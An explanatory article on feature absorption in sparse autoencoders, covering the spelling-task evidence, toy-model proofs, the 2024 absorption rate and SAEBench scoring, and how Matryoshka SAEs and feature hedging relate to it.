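# The feature absorption metric for sparse autoencoders: how it works, how it has been used and what it misses

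## Feature absorption and the spelling task that revealed it, 2024

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can read. One part may look like a detector for words that start with S, firing on nearly all of them but not on a few, such as "short". For each of these exceptions, a narrower part, such as one for the word "short" itself, also carries the information about the first letter. Someone who relied on the S-detector alone would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the S.

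In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the fault and proposed a way to measure it. The work came out of LASR Labs, a London research programme in AI safety, where Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised the 2024 team. David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar are equal first authors. With Bloom, they presented a first version at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on interpretable AI. Satvik Golechha joined the author list for the later version, which had an oral slot at the main NeurIPS conference on 4 December 2025. An early title ended with "in Spelling Tasks". The final title omits that phrase, and the final abstract makes a much broader claim, that absorption follows whenever an autoencoder optimises for sparsity and the underlying concepts form a hierarchy.

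### Sparse autoencoders and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. According to a widely held hypothesis, each concept the model represents, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations. Tokens starting with S, for example, would share a component along an "S" direction. Models seem to represent far more features than an activation has numbers, which is possible only if the directions overlap slightly. This overlap makes single neurons hard to interpret.

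A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It has two halves:

- the encoder turns an activation a into a list of mostly zero values, f = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc), where σ sets negative values to zero;
- the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list, â = W_dec·f + b_dec.

Each entry in f is a latent. A latent has an encoder vector, which determines when and how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two vectors need not match. The number of latents in the dictionary is the SAE's width, often many thousands, and the average number active on a token is its L0. The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active latents. To keep the number low, some designs penalize the total strength of all active latents (an L1 penalty), and others cap how many can be active (TopK).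 Researchers hope that each latent will end up tracking one feature.

Checking that hope requires an outside reference. Chanin and colleagues used a probe, a simple linear classifier (here logistic regression) trained on labelled activations. The probe's weights give a direction, which serves as a proxy for where the feature lies. To find the matching latents, they used k-sparse probing, which picks the k latents that together classify the feature best and then trains a probe on those alone. These one or few latents are the feature's main latents.

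### Why first letters

To say that a latent failed to fire, one has to know where it should have fired, and for most concepts nobody has a complete set of labels. First letters are an exception, since a line of code can label every token in the vocabulary. The model must also know the answer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, does: given ten worked examples in the prompt, it names first letters with high accuracy whatever the token's length, although its accuracy at spelling out whole tokens drops as they get longer. (Whether spelling is typical of what models represent is another matter.)

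The prompts followed a fixed template:

`{token} has the first letter: {capitalized_first_letter}`

A prompt might give the first letters of "tartan" (T) and "mirth" (M), then stop where the model should give the first letter of "dog" (D). The researchers used the activation at the "dog" token, not at the end of the prompt, for both the probes and the SAEs. They held back a fifth of the tokens for testing.

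Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a large public set that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. For most letters, one or two latents clearly aligned with the probe, but they did worse as classifiers than the probe in every SAE tested. In SAEs with a low L0, the first-letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. SAEs with a high L0 showed the reverse pattern.

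Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. The best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, had a substantial effect on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. This is roughly what one would expect if a different latent represented the letter for some tokens, though the experiment was not designed to show that.

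### The case of "short"

The clearest evidence comes from one SAE at layer 3, with a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and has an F1 of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It does not fire on the token "_short", where the underscore stands for a leading space, even though the probe classifies this token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

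Latent 1085 points slightly in the S direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about the same amount of "S" to the reconstruction. The comparison must be with latent 6510's strength on other S-words, since latent 6510 is off on this one.

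To test whether the model uses that small component, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, setting one latent at a time to zero. They first added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that inserting the SAE did not itself disturb the model. They then measured how each ablation changed the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its mean score for the 25 wrong ones. Removing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, and every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5.

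That result could also mean that latent 1085 matters because it identifies the word, which the model may need to know before it can spell it. To test this, the researchers repeated the ablation after projecting the probe direction out of latent 1085, leaving the rest of the latent's output unchanged. The effect disappeared, so for this token the causally important part of the "short" latent is its S component.

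The model's activation for "short" still contains the S, so the gap is in the SAE. A member of the team wrote in the discussion under the forum summary of *A is for Absorption* that the work is about "measurement error in the SAE method" and not about how the model spells.

### Why training produces absorption

A result for one token in one SAE could be an accident of training. To isolate a cause, Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with artificial activations made from four features they had chosen, all at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They then trained an SAE on these activations with exactly four latents and an L1 penalty.

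When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one feature, the child, fire only when the 25% feature, the parent, was also present, just as a token can be "short" only if it starts with S. The child still fired on 5% of inputs overall. After this change, the parent's latent fired only when the parent was present without the child, although its decoder still wrote the pure parent direction. The child's latent still fired for the child, but its decoder wrote both the parent and child directions. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as well as before.

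The paper's appendix has a short proof of why this pays. Call the parent direction f₁ and the child direction f₂, each of length 1 and at right angles. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption), and consider an SAE with these vectors:

- latent 1: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁
- latent 2: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

Only three kinds of input can occur, because the child never appears alone.

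| Input | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | p₁₀ | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| f₁ + f₂ | p₁₁ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂ |
| neither | p₀₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ, so reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity cost does. Adding up the firing strengths, weighted by probability, gives

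p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. The toy model's rates make p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. With no absorption the cost is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30. Halfway it is 0.275, and with complete absorption it is 0.25. A sixth of the cost has gone, and the reconstruction is no worse.

The proof compares SAEs within one chosen family and shows that those with more absorption score better. It does not show that training must end up in that family, so it does not by itself establish that sparsity causes absorption. The toy experiment partly fills this gap, because an ordinary training run did reach the absorbed solution. *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a forum version of the proof from the winter 2024–25 cohort of the MATS research programme, uses elephants and animals instead of letters. It argues that any design that rewards sparsity should show the same fault.

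Absorption also improves sparsity when sparsity is measured by counting active latents instead of adding up their strengths. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* uses the phrase "Sam is short" as an example. The feature "starts with S" is present on two words and the feature "short" on one, so representing each feature wherever it occurs takes three firings. If the S latent skips "short", two are enough. TopK designs have no L1 penalty, but they still benefit from absorption because a latent saved on one feature can reduce the error somewhere else. Chanin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on twelve artificial features and found the same pattern.

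### Partial absorption

In the basic toy model, every feature fires at the same strength, which is unrealistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the main latent no longer always shut off. These were the sample firings:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Main latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
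| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The absorbing latent adds the parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match changes in the parent's strength, and the main latent makes up the difference. In these figures the absorbing latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent, which leaves the main latent to add 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the absorbing latent supplies slightly too much and the main latent turns off. Even in the second row the two latents sum to 1.49, well below the 2.00 that unabsorbed latents would sum to. This is partial absorption. In full absorption, the main latents do not activate at all.

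The effect also appears, though more weakly, without a strict hierarchy. In another run, the child appeared with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The main latent then fired at 0.67 when both were present, against 1.00 for the parent alone. *Feature Hedging* (2025), which contrasts absorption with a different fault of SAEs, lists hierarchical features as a requirement for absorption. That fits the toy results for the full form, but the partial form seems to need only a strong tendency for the features to occur together.

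### Splitting, and whether absorption is a defect

Researchers already knew about feature splitting, in which a general latent in a narrow SAE can divide into several specific ones in a wider SAE. The spelling task produced more examples. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L. A k-sparse probe for the letter L improves markedly with two latents instead of one, but a probe for N barely improves.

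Chanin and colleagues do not regard this kind of splitting as necessarily a problem, because both halves are easy to find and describe, and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent has scattered exceptions, and the missing cases are in latents that appear to be about something else. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* is more critical of splitting. It treats the replacement of a general concept such as "punctuation mark" with a set of narrow ones as a pathology in itself, though it still ranks absorption as worse.

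In a comment on the forum summary, Jiaxing Wu questioned whether absorption was a defect, asking what was "pathological" about it. Wu suggested that an SAE with too few latents for every feature might reasonably give some child features their own latents and leave the rest mixed together in the parent. Alternatively, the label might be wrong. The latent might mean "starts with E and is not elephant", and automatic labelling methods might have missed the second condition.

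A shortage of latents cannot fully explain absorption, because the toy SAE had one latent for each feature and absorption still occurred. The point about labels is stronger, since the latent does in a sense mean "starts with E, except for these words", and a careful enough description would include the exceptions. The reply in the thread was that, in practice, absorption makes SAEs confusing to use and gets in the way of tracing circuits, the chains of latents through which a model carries out a task. A spelling circuit ought to need one "starts with E" latent. With absorption, it also needs the latent for "Europe" and every other word latent that has absorbed the feature, which clutters the diagram with nodes.

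The other objection, from Chanin and colleagues, concerns using latents to detect things such as bias or deception, where a latent that fails to fire on arbitrary cases gives false reassurance. *Sparsity is the enemy* gives the hypothetical example of a "deception" latent that has actually learned "deception except in 2027". This shows the limit of Wu's remedy, because someone has to find the exceptions before writing a better label. That is easy for first letters, where a full list of S-words exists, but there is no such list for deception.

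Because absorption leaves a latent's encoder and decoder visibly mismatched, researchers might allow it and use the mismatch as a clue to the hierarchy of the model's features. Chanin and colleagues offer this only as a possible direction, and warn that the encoder and decoder may differ for other reasons.

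## How absorption is scored: the 2024 rate and the SAEBench version

In the toy model, the researchers had chosen the true features themselves, so they could see which latent had taken over which direction. In a language model, they have only the probe. For each token, a measure of absorption has to establish that the main latents missed or nearly missed it, and that some other latent represented the letter in their place.

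Researchers score absorption in two ways. Chanin and colleagues test whether the substitute latent affects the model's answer. SAEBench, a later suite of eight tests for SAEs, measures how much of the probe direction the substitute latent supplies. The two methods can give very different scores for the same SAE, and the SAEBench score depends on settings that its users describe in conflicting ways.

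### The 2024 absorption rate

The original procedure runs separately for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Start with the single latent that best classifies the letter, and add another as long as each addition raises the F1 of the k-sparse probe by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the misses. These are the test tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
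3. On each miss, rank the SAE's latents by their ablation effect on the model's answer.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the top latent has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the count by the probe's true positives, which are all the tokens it correctly assigns to the letter.

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / probe true positives

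Zeroing thousands of latents one at a time would take thousands of runs of the model, so step 3 approximates the effects with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation. To save more time, if a letter has more than 200 misses, the procedure tests a random 200 and estimates the total from those. If a letter had 1,000 misses and 60 of the 200 tested were absorptions, the estimate would be 300.

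The absorption rate is a share of all the words the probe recognises, not just of those the main latents miss. Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S-words, the main latents miss 400 of them, and 50 of those misses have a clear absorber. The rate is 5%, even though the main latents miss 40% of the words. The other 350 misses don't raise the rate, whatever caused them.

### The case for the thresholds

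Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the data and say each is roughly in the middle of a range that gives similar results.

| Threshold | Value | Range they consider workable |
|---|---|---|
| F1 gain needed to add a main latent | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | above 0, below 0.05 |
| Lead over the second-largest ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |

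For the letter L, which splits into capital and lowercase latents, the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01, so any cut-off between those values gives the same answer. The required lead of 1.0 is also easily met in a clear case such as "_short". These are typical examples, though, not a sweep over the thresholds. Chanin and colleagues did test one other choice. When they compared the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter, instead of the average wrong letter, the curves for layers 0 to 3 were nearly identical. They kept the average, which gave slightly lower rates.

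The cosine threshold mainly saves computing time by ruling out obviously unrelated latents before the slower ablation. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15. The filter is weak on its own. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 (1/√2304), and roughly one random direction in nine would pass the 0.025 threshold.

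The metric therefore relies mostly on the ablation test. That test leaves out the control from the "_short" case, which showed that the latent mattered for its S component and not just for identifying the word, so some of the tokens it counts as absorption could be false positives.

### What the 2024 rate leaves out

Chanin and colleagues nevertheless expect the rate to be too low overall, and call it a conservative baseline. It counts only full absorption, so a token is excluded even if the main latent fires at only a tenth of its usual strength. It also requires one dominant absorber. If two latents share the letter equally, neither will lead the other by 1.0, and the token does not count.

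The rate also stops working in the model's later layers. The ablation acts at the position of the word being spelled, but the model gives its answer at the end of the prompt. Around layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, attention copies the first letter from the word to the final position. After that, changing the latents at the word has almost no effect on the answer, and the measured rate falls towards zero whether or not the SAE absorbs features. Chanin and colleagues therefore report only layers 0 to 17, though they believe absorption continues in later layers. Ablation is also slow, and it needs a task that the model can reliably answer with a single token.

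Their appendix sketches a looser version that avoids these problems. It replaces the ablation effect with a latent's contribution to the probe direction:

contribution of latent i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · p)

Here fᵢ is the latent's activation, dᵢ is its decoder vector and p is the unit-length probe direction. Dividing by a · p, the projection of the model's activation a onto the probe, gives the latent's share of the letter signal. A latent would count as an absorber if its share passed some threshold. One further change would let several latents reach the threshold together, and another would allow the main latents to fire weakly.

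Chanin and colleagues decided against this version because they aimed to prove that absorption happens in real models, and because the extra thresholds are hard to set in a principled way. They think counting partial absorption better shows how much absorption there is in an SAE, while requiring silence better shows whether a latent can be trusted as a classifier.

### The SAEBench score

SAEBench adopted the looser version in two stages. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta of *SAEBench* on 10 December 2024. It changed little except the test for an absorber. The main latents still had to miss the token, but now a single other latent had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and supply at least 40% of the activation's projection onto it.

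Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 with a more flexible score, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in the *SAEBench* paper. David Chanin and Demian Till implemented the score. Chanin and Joseph Bloom are the only people who worked on both papers.

Karvonen and colleagues dropped ablation because a benchmark should work at every layer. They had also found, by inspecting individual cases, that the 2024 rate was missing a good deal. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved a weakly firing main latent, several absorbers at once, or both. The price is that the new score no longer checks whether the model uses the substitute latent, and the two approaches can disagree, as Jakub Dvořák (2026) found for capitalised words in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*

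The first steps are almost unchanged. SAEBench uses the same kind of probe and the same 0.03 rule for the main latents, considering up to 10 of them. For each test token, let P be the projection of the model's activation onto the probe, M the summed contributions of the main latents, and A the summed contributions of the absorbing latents. A token can receive a score above zero only if it meets three conditions:

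1. The probe classifies it correctly.
2. M < P, so the main latents do not account for all of the letter.
3. A / P ≥ τ_pa, so the absorbers supply at least a set share of it.

A latent can count towards A only if its contribution is positive and its cosine with the probe is at least τ_ps. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max largest contributions count. The token's score is then

absorption score = A / (A + M)

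which is the absorbers' share of what the SAE's latents say about the letter. Other tokens score 0, and the final figure is the average over tokens that the probe gets right.

A higher score means more absorption, which is bad. On most of SAEBench's other tests higher is better, so the paper's charts show 1 minus the absorption score. An SAE that scores 0.12 appears as 0.88.

The test is still fairly slow without ablation. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, it takes 26 minutes for each SAE with a width of about 16,000, after 33 minutes of setup. Only one of the other tests takes longer.

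### Two sets of settings

The formula leaves τ_pa, τ_ps and A_max to be chosen. In the paper's table of settings, τ_pa is 0, τ_ps is −1 and A_max is the size of the whole dictionary. These values remove every restriction on absorbers, because any share is at least 0, no cosine is below −1, and there is no effective limit on the number of latents. Every latent outside the main set therefore counts if it has any positive contribution.

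This matters because decoder vectors overlap. If 60 latents are active on a token, perhaps half will point slightly towards the S direction by chance, and the score counts all of these as absorbers. Latents that point slightly away from S would tend to cancel their contributions in the reconstruction, but the formula leaves those latents out.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) describe a stricter rule in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, which proposes a new kind of SAE. They state that they follow the benchmark's scoring. In their account, at most three latents can count as absorbers, each needs a cosine of at least 0.1, and together they must supply at least 40% of the projection. A cosine of 0.1 is nearly five times the typical chance value in Gemma-2-2B, so this threshold excludes most accidental overlap. It also excludes some real absorbers, because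 Chanin and colleagues found absorbers with cosines from 0.05 to 0.15. The "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12, so it only just passes.

Dalili and Mahdavi also report the full absorption score. It is the share of correctly classified tokens on which all the main latents are inactive and the largest other contributor has a cosine of at least 0.025 and supplies at least 40% of the projection. This score is close to the December 2024 beta and is the SAEBench number most like the 2024 rate, though it lacks a causal test. The score A / (A + M) is often called the absorption fraction to distinguish it from the full absorption score.

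### Three invented tokens

A small example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Take three tokens that the probe classifies correctly, each with a projection P of 10:

- On token (a), the main latent contributes 0 and one absorber contributes 8. The absorber passes the 2024 ablation test.
- On token (b), the main latent contributes 3 and two absorbers contribute 3 and 2.
- On token (c), the main latent contributes 9 and twenty other latents contribute 0.05 each.

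Assume that the absorbers in (a) and (b) have cosines above 0.1.

| Token | 2024 rate | Fraction, unrestricted settings | Fraction, stricter rule | Full absorption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1 | 8/8 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) | 0 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| (c) | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.575 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Token (b) accounts for most of the difference between the 2024 rate and the fraction. It is a case of partial absorption, and the 2024 rate does not count it because the main latent is still active.

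Whether token (c) shows absorption is more doubtful. Its main latent makes nine-tenths of the total contribution and no other latent stands out, yet it scores 0.10 under the unrestricted settings. With forty such latents instead of twenty, the score would be 2/11, or about 0.18, so an SAE with more active latents could look worse through chance overlap alone. If the main latent contributed 10 instead of 9, the second condition would fail and the score would drop to 0, even with the same twenty latents active.

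A cap of three absorbers nearly removes the problem by itself, because only 0.15 of the small contributions would count and the score for (c) would be 0.15/9.15, or about 0.016. The 40% requirement then reduces the score to 0, since 0.15 is 1.5% of the projection.

The stricter rule also has a sharp cutoff. If the absorbers in (b) contributed 2 and 1.9, their share of the projection would be 39%, and the token would score 0 instead of about 0.57. A low cosine can also reduce the score to 0. If the absorber in (a) had a cosine of 0.05, the token would still count as fully absorbed, but its fraction would be 0.

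### Which settings produced the published scores

That last possibility helps identify which rule produced published results. Under the unrestricted settings, a fully absorbed token always has a fraction of 1, because M is 0 and the formula becomes A/A. A letter's average fraction therefore cannot be lower than its full absorption score.

In actual results, the full absorption score is sometimes higher than the average absorption fraction. Hugging Face hosts a SAEBench results file from April 2025 for an SAE in the release *gemma-2-2b-res-snap-matryoshka-dc*, at layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B, which is well past the layers where the 2024 rate can be used. For the letter C, the average fraction is 0.517 and the full score is 0.548. For S, the figures are 0.232 and 0.280, and the full score is also higher for A, B, K and O. Dalili and Mahdavi report a larger gap for a TopK SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of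 60, with an average fraction of 11.6% and full absorption of 22.0%.

If the file uses the same definition of full absorption, the unrestricted settings cannot have produced these numbers. The stricter rule could have, through absorbers with cosines between 0.025 and 0.1. It is not completely certain which settings were used, because the file lists the 0.03 threshold and the limit of 10 main latents but none of the three values for absorbers.

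It is less clear which settings produced the charts in the SAEBench paper. According to the README in a copy of the code, *SAE Bench*, the default configuration reproduces the paper's results. If the defaults did not change between the paper and the April file, the charts also came from stricter settings than those in the paper's own table. This seems the likelier explanation, but it is an inference from the outputs. Researchers who need an exact match can use the frozen branch stable_paper_version, which the package's PyPI page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommends for reproducing the paper.

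### Reading a reported score

Even with the settings fixed, the fraction and the full score can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main layers of Gemma-2-2B and compared four SAEs on the result. These are their scores at layer 12, on the model's main stream of activations:

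| SAE | Average fraction | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original model | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| The same SAE with 25% of its weights removed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| The same SAE with 50% of its weights removed | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Trained on the compressed model | 0.355 | 0.001 |

The last SAE is the worst of the four by the fraction and the best by the full score. Its main latents almost never go silent, but other latents supply a large part of the letter signal. This could be widespread partial absorption, or the SAE could be spreading each letter over many latents without latents for particular words absorbing it. Neither score distinguishes the two. This SAE also averaged 2.4 main latents per letter, against 1.2 for the original, and having more main latents makes it less likely that all of them are silent at once.

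The direction of the scale can also be unclear. Gupte and colleagues treat higher absorption scores as better in one chart caption, but in their appendix a higher fraction means more absorption. The two are consistent only if the chart shows 1 minus the score.

A single average hides large differences between letters. In the layer 23 file, full absorption ranges from 0 for J, X and Z to 55% for C. The overall figure of 10.9% gives every letter equal weight, so the 109 tokens for X count as much as the 2,827 for S. The SAEBench paper seems to describe pooling all the tokens, which would give 15.5%, with C alone supplying three-tenths of the absorbed tokens.

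## What the measure has shown about SAE designs and training choices, 2024 to 2026

Chanin and colleagues applied the 2024 rate to hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one. Most of these SAEs came from Gemma Scope, had widths of about 16,000 or 65,000, and used the JumpReLU design, in which each latent stays off below a learned threshold. To show that absorption was not limited to one design or model, they also trained L1 SAEs on the early layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. They found absorption in these SAEs too.

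Within Gemma Scope, wider SAEs had higher absorption rates, and so did SAEs with a lower L0. Both trends fit the toy model. A latent for "short" can absorb the "starts with S" feature only if the SAE has such a latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more of them. When only a few latents can be active at once, leaving one off also helps more. The rate followed no clear trend across layers 0 to 17. It varied widely by letter, and different SAEs absorbed different letters.

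Raising L0 does not solve the problem, because latents in high-L0 SAEs tend to fire too broadly. Both absorption scores use only words that start with the letter, so they don't penalize an S latent that also fires on thousands of other words. When false alarms were counted as well as misses, the first-letter latents performed best as classifiers at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. These ranges are based on averages over letters, and latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE would not be enough to solve the problem.

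### Seven designs compared

The 2024 survey included too few SAEs of other designs to rank them. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same 500 million tokens of text, in the same order. The widths were about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and L0 ran from 20 to about 1,000. The main results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at the largest width. (Absorption followed a different pattern in the other model, the much smaller Pythia-160M.)

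The designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents down. The last column ranks them by reconstruction, meaning how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations.

| Design | How it limits active latents | Reconstruction rank, L0 below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens | 1 |
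| TopK | Keeps the k strongest activations on each token | 2 |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | 3 |
| Gated | Separates whether a latent fires from how strongly it fires | 4 |
| Matryoshka | Uses BatchTopK, but nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation | 5 |
| P-anneal | Uses a penalty that shifts during training from total strength towards the number of active latents | 6 |
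| ReLU | Uses a plain L1 penalty | 7 |

SAE designs rank quite differently on absorption than on reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs do best on absorption but are fifth on reconstruction. P-anneal SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption and lose to them on reconstruction. The ReLU design is last on both. Before these results, most developers had judged new designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity, which would have led them to pass over Matryoshka SAEs.

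Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead the other designs by 30 to 40% on their clearest tests, including absorption. But at an L0 above about 200, which is higher than most researchers use, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than the others on the benchmark's tests.

Absorption also gets worse in every design as width grows from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. The same happens in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Over the same range, reconstruction improves and individual latents become easier for a language model to describe. So the latents of a wider SAE can look better individually while its general latents fail to fire on more of the inputs they should cover.

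All the SAEBench SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so the widest had the least training for their size. This is probably not the main cause. When Karvonen and colleagues tested two of the designs at a width of 16,000 during training, most scores were close to their final values after a tenth of the tokens, but they warn that larger dictionaries may need more tokens.

### Why comparisons need matched L0

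Absorption falls as L0 rises, so a difference in absorption between two designs may reflect their sparsity levels rather than the designs themselves. For example, if a new design scores 0.2 at an L0 of 100 and an older one scores 0.3 at an L0 of 40, the older design might also reach 0.2 with 100 latents per token.

Matching L0 is easy for TopK designs, where the developer sets the number of active latents directly. In designs with a penalty, the developer can only adjust the penalty and measure the L0 that results from training. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for the same six L0 values throughout but did not always hit them. They recommend training several SAEs of each design at L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside comparable baselines, and comparing the whole curves. A single pair of SAEs might also differ by chance.

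Accidental overlaps between latents are unlikely to explain the fall, since they would push the SAEBench score up as L0 rises.

The best L0 depends on the goal. People find latents easier to interpret at a low L0, but a high L0 improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### How Matryoshka training discourages absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to let SAEs grow without losing their general latents. They put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested SAEs at once. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors:

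loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

Here âₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn common, general features, and later ones can specialise. The full loss also has a standard term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

The parent and child features from the toy model show why this works against absorption. Suppose the smallest nested SAE contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both features are present, the activation is f₁ + f₂. The parent's latent fires at 1 − δ, where δ is the degree of absorption, so the small SAE produces (1 − δ)f₁ and its squared error is

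‖f₁ + f₂ − (1 − δ)f₁‖² = 1 + δ²

In an ordinary SAE, the child's latent would make up the difference. The inner reconstruction can't use that latent, so complete absorption doubles its error from 1 to 2, although absorption still makes the SAE sparser.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, using a tree of features in which each child could appear only with its parent. In a standard SAE, the latents for parent features stopped activating whenever a child was present. In a Matryoshka SAE, they kept activating, and the decoder vectors matched the true features with only small overlaps.

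Their second test, which didn't involve spelling, used a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but its female-words latent still fired on them. This example is hand-picked and has no absorption score, but it shows the same fault as the "short" example.

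On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with the existing SAEBench SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 320. At a width of 65,536 and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average main latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

This comparison is mostly fair, since both SAEs have the same rule for choosing active latents and the same training data, width and L0. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's code but do not say which of its scores they report. They describe main latents that fail to activate, which fits the full absorption score better than the fraction.

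The two-point loss in explained variance is small, and at higher L0 values the language model predicts text about as well with either reconstruction. Training takes about 50% longer with five nested SAEs. The averages across widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 match the SAEBench finding that Matryoshka SAEs hold steady or improve on almost all tests, while other designs often get worse.

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the number of nested SAEs in shorter training runs. Using three instead of five improved reconstruction but made absorption worse. Using ten reduced absorption slightly, but reconstruction got worse and the latents became harder to describe. The pressure on the inner levels can therefore be adjusted, but the setting with the least absorption is not the best on other tests.

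### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, first released in May 2025, David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso identified a drawback of this pressure that the absorption score does not detect. An SAE with too few latents for all the features tends to mix related features, which they call hedging. Hedging affects the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE because each level is in effect a narrow SAE.

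The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent and two features, a parent that appears alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child on another 5%. These are the same rates as in the original toy model. Ideally the latent would point along the parent and ignore the child. Its average squared error would then be 0.050, all of it from inputs where the child is present. But if the latent tilts towards the child by an angle θ, in both the encoder and the decoder, the average error becomes

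0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest, at 0.038, when the angle is about 13 degrees. At that angle, the latent's child component is about 0.24 times its parent component. The SAE that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained had a ratio of about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because the child never appears without the parent, so the tilt never makes the latent fire on an extra input.

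Hedging and absorption are close to opposites. Absorption comes from the reward for sparsity and gets worse as the SAE gets wider, while hedging comes from the reward for accurate reconstruction and gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Absorption distorts only the parent's encoder, but hedging distorts both its encoder and its decoder. Hedging also doesn't need a hierarchy, because a correlation between two features is enough. If the correlation is negative, the latent subtracts some of the second feature.

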